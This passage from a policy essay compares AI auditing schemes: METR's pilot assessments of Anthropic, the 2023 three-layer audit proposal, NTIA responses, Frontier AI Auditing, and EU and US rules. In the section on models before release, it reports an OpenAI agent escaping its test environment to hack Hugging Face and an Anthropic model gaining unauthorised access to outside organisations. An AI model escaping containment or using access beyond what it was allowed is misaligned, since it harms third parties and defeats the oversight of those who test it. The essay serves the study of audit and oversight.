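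METR's experience suggests that an auditor that takes no fee is still not fully independent of the company it audits. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the 2026 assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that METR would get access like an employee's, lists independence as a requirement for evaluators, including holding no equity in the company. METR could meet the equity condition and still depend on Anthropic's goodwill for access.

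METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and some of its judgements. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

The companies' formal powers over what METR publishes have changed over the year:

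| METR publication | What the company could do | Effect, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto publication altogether | METR reworded one minor point; its major conclusions did not depend on the missing detail |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave the pilot silently; no right to approve the public report | METR lost some supporting detail but, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions |
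| Assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had done so | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic gave up its veto, yet the public saw less of the evidence that mattered, partly because of the subject being assessed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relays Anthropic's explanation that the redactions covered confidential information that could help other AI developers. Details of how a company speeds up its research are more valuable to competitors than most arguments about sabotage. The same difficulty will probably affect any thorough governance audit, because the records most useful to an auditor are often those a company least wants to publish.

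An auditor can be both independent and collaborative in how it conducts its work. Companies routinely hire penetration testers, who try to break into their computer systems and then help repair the weaknesses. METR likewise worked closely with Anthropic and still criticised the company's reasoning in public. But as long as access is voluntary, the auditor has to consider whether the company will invite it back, no matter who pays for the audit. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure more than a different source of funds would, and auditors and companies could still cooperate on the details.

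As a complement, Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit unit that reports to the company's board and brings in outside specialists. Such a unit could see confidential material more easily and examine it more often. It would give the directors better information, but the public would still have to trust the company's account of what the unit found.

### Models at work before release

Harm can also start before a provider releases a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the EU's AI Office was seeking information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 about two incidents that summer: an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In early December the EU was still assessing the companies' replies,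 and formal investigations could follow that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

An application audit would not have covered an agent in a test environment, because there was no product to audit. A model audit might have revealed that the model was good at hacking, but it might also have come too late, since a model can do damage during tests of its abilities. An outside auditor running similar tests would need equally secure containment.

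The governance audit is the best fit. It covers confidential high-risk projects, so an auditor could ask how the company isolates its tests, who may approve a dangerous test and who can stop it. Those questions might have exposed a weak procedure, but the audit would not have caught an agent while it was misbehaving. A governance auditor checks procedures only from time to time, and the scheme assigns continuous monitoring to the application audit, which begins only once there is a product.

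METR's pilot came closer to filling this gap than any of the three audits that Mökander and colleagues describe, because it covered the models companies were using internally, whether or not they had released them. METR published its warning about rogue deployments in May, before the summer's incidents, though those incidents were not necessarily rogue deployments in METR's sense. METR also had no power to make the companies change anything. One fairly simple amendment to the scheme would be to treat a company's own use of a model as an application, with its own audit and logs, from the first day staff use the model.

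## How later audit proposals and policies use the three layers

Since 2023, other researchers have proposed their own ways of auditing AI companies, and governments have adopted rules that resemble parts of the three-layer scheme. Not all of this is evidence that the 2023 paper influenced them. A citation shows that a later author knew of the paper, but it may support only a passing remark. Work that adopts the three audits and builds on them is better evidence. Resemblance alone is poor evidence, because Mökander and colleagues drew on older auditing traditions that others could also have used.

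### What reached Washington

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable. It received more than 1,400 comments. At least two of them, both dated 12 June 2023, cited the paper, and each had one of the paper's authors among its signatories.

Mökander, then a fellow at Princeton, was one of nine people who signed the submission to NTIA from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2023). One paragraph summarizes all three audits and how they inform each other. The signatories asked for a standard-setting body, tests of whether systems are fit for their purpose, scrutiny from several vantage points, and oversight of the government's own AI, but they didn't ask NTIA to adopt the three-layered scheme. The closest they came to the paper's central claim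 was a general principle that nobody should judge a whole system by one element alone.

In *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, a submission from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Thornton, Schuett and colleagues (2023) urged the government to require third-party model and governance audits of foundation models, the large models on which others build products. They didn't ask for application audits, but this doesn't mean they rejected the third layer, since they limited their submission to foundation models and noted that narrower systems need auditing too.

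Later proposals also addressed much of what the 2023 paper had set aside. They argued that a company should not have exclusive control over when an audit happens, who conducts it, what it covers and whether the results are published. Several auditors could examine the same company and compare their findings, which would give each a reason to be more thorough. France already requires two firms to audit the accounts of listed companies jointly. The proposals also held that the government should be able to stop the release of a sufficiently harmful model or pause its training. Under the 2023 scheme, the provider decides what to do about an unwelcome finding.

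Thornton and colleagues would also start earlier, with a risk assessment before training, when a developer can still remove data that might teach a model to design biological weapons. The model audit in the 2023 scheme takes place after initial training, when fixing the same problem would be much more expensive.

NTIA published its conclusions in March 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). A footnote in the report cites the 2023 paper to support the point that evaluators will often need a company's collaboration to give full assurance. This point is Claim 3 in the paper, the weakest of its seven claims. The report does not cite the paper for the three layers.

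The demand for model and governance audits appears in another footnote as one side of a dispute. Several business groups had told NTIA that compulsory outside audits were premature because there were no accepted standards. NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk models and systems "as needed", but it didn't divide these evaluations into three layers.

Some passages resemble the three-layer scheme. Goodman writes that a comprehensive evaluation could cover "governance, architecture, and applications", but credits this to other commenters. She also concludes that developers should tell the companies deploying their models about intended uses, and that those companies should report actual impacts back so that developers can make adjustments. This is very close to the feedback loop between the three audits. She bases this conclusion on the comments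 as a whole, in which many commenters argued for spreading responsibility along the supply chain.

The chapter on financial auditing shows a clearer trace of the Princeton submission. Its sentence on how audits give investors assurance is identical to one in the submission, which Goodman doesn't cite at that point. Whoever drafted the chapter had almost certainly read the submission, and so had seen a summary of the three audits, but they used its description of how accountants work instead.

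### Reuse by the paper's own circle

The clearest case of reuse is the 2024 blueprint by Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, all of whom had signed the Princeton submission. It shows that the scheme isn't specific to text, since the division between company, model and product works equally well for an image generator. But Mökander led both the blueprint and the original paper, so the blueprint is better described as a new version of the scheme than as evidence that outsiders found it useful.

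### From three layers to the whole company

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues survey current practice and propose their own approach. They cite layered approaches as earlier work but make the whole company the main unit of an audit. They do this to avoid what they call abstraction errors, where an auditor examines one component in isolation and misses risks that come from how it interacts with the rest.

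Suppose an auditor correctly reports that a model reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. If the company keeps the model on a poorly protected server, a thief could copy it and train the refusals away, so the report would understate the danger. An audit could also overstate the danger, because a model that does badly in tests may be fairly safe behind good filters and monitoring.

To avoid such errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices. These categories differ from the three layers of the 2023 scheme. Digital systems include both models and the products that the company builds on them, while hardware has no layer of its own in the 2023 scheme.

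The 2023 paper had already addressed part of this criticism. Its central claim is effectively a warning against abstraction errors, in different terms. The paper's governance auditor could also examine a company's security procedures.

Other parts of the criticism do apply. The 2023 model audit covers leaks of training data but not theft of the model itself. The model auditor also tests the model before anyone adapts it, so filters that the provider adds later go unexamined until an application audit, if there is one. Most importantly, none of the three auditors has the job of combining the findings into a judgement of the company. Each passes a report to the others, and a risk that arises between two layers may not be any auditor's responsibility.

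A drawback of a single company-wide audit is that one team must combine expertise that three separate audits would leave to specialists. But the two approaches are compatible, because a lead auditor could commission the separate audits and take responsibility for the overall conclusion, much as the auditor of a corporate group relies on the auditors of its subsidiaries.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. At higher levels, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's word. The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies among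 them.

Assurance levels improve on the 2023 scheme, which specifies how much access each auditor needs but not how thorough the audit must be. Under that scheme, a week's work by two people and a year's work by twenty could both be called governance audits, and knowing the assurance level lets a reader tell them apart.

Gomez and colleagues (2025) propose internal audit units that might examine model-level, system-level and governance-level controls. This division resembles the three layers, but that is weak evidence that they borrowed from the 2023 paper, because internal auditors in many industries already distinguish technical controls from those that apply to the whole organisation. The system level also differs from the application layer because it covers the developer's own systems, including the safeguards around a model, whereas an application audit can examine a product that another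 company has built.

Both later schemes centre on the developer. In the invented example of the clinic's chatbot, an auditor under these schemes might examine the model and the provider's safeguards and management, but nobody would have to examine the chatbot.

This focus on providers makes sense partly because they now run some of the most widely used chatbots themselves, so auditing their systems covers much of what the public uses. Gomez and colleagues are also mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, which the developer is usually best placed to control. But the focus does little to protect a job applicant rejected by a badly designed hiring product. Another company may have introduced the fault when it adapted the model, and the provider may never hear of it.

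### The European Union's rules

In 2023 Mökander and colleagues complained that the EU's draft AI Act had nothing like a governance audit or a model audit. The final Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

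| Part of the 2023 scheme | Closest EU rule | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | Commitment 8 of the Code: clear responsibilities for systemic risk, adequate resources and a healthy risk culture | The company, with outside assurance "as appropriate" |
| Model audit | The Act's duty to evaluate models with systemic risk, including by trying to make them misbehave | The company under the Act; independent evaluators as well under the Code, with exceptions |
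| Application audit | The Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Usually the product's own provider; an outside body for some products, including many medical devices |
| Findings passed between audits | The Act's duty to give developers documentation on a model's capabilities and limits | No routine outside check, though regulators can ask for the documentation |

The model layer has the strongest counterpart. A company that signs the Code agrees to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable given the shortage of evaluators, but it lets a company comply without an external audit. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts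 to do so, and to demand the access they need. Auditors using this power would not need the voluntary collaboration that Claim 3 calls for.

Commitment 8 resembles the governance audit in subject but not in method. It requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who gives the board assurance that it is adequate. A governance auditor would ask about the same matters. But the Code mostly leaves the company to organise these roles itself, and an internal audit unit can provide the assurance. Commitment 8 is therefore closer to the proposal by Gomez and colleagues than to an external governance audit.

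The EU's rules improve on the 2023 scheme, which keeps the full governance report private. Signatories send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, their safety frameworks and a report on each model with systemic risk. However, the companies write these reports themselves, so the regulator gets more information but no auditor's opinion of it. The Act also fills a smaller gap by requiring providers to document a model's energy use, which none of the three audits clearly covers.

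The Act obliges a provider to tell developers what its model can and can't do, but developers have no general duty to send their products' logs back to the provider. If the clinic's chatbot gave bad advice, the clinic might have to report a serious incident to the authorities, but the provider might not learn enough to correct the model. The feedback that Mökander and colleagues wanted would still depend largely on contracts and goodwill.

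The timing suggests that these rules weren't a response to the paper's complaint. The Council of the EU, in which national governments negotiate laws, added provisions on general-purpose AI to its version of the Act in December 2022, two months before the preprint appeared. ChatGPT's success then put pressure on legislators to go further. The division of roles in Commitment 8 also has a precedent in banks and other large companies, which have long separated the staff who take risks from those who monitor them and those who audit both. Some of the people who drafted the Act or the Code may have read the paper, but the resemblance doesn't show that they did.

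### American commitments and state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two best-known US state laws on the most capable models, do not require developers to undergo an outside audit.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further on this point. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

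A governance audit examines a company's internal controls, and outsiders have examined this layer least. If the auditors get access to company records and staff, the accord could provide an outside check of these controls, which voluntary testing of models has not done. The announced deadlines leave open whether the auditors will also test models, and they apply to the six companies, not to the many developers who build products on their models. An internal safety team is not a substitute for an internal audit unit, because the team may design the controls that someone else needs to check.

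The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so at first the auditors will have no common standard to check them against. They could spend that month on an open-ended risk audit, which Claim 1 recommends when standards are missing. Once the standards exist, a company may prefer an audit that only confirms it meets them. Since each company hires its own auditor, an auditor that insists on asking wider questions risks losing the client.
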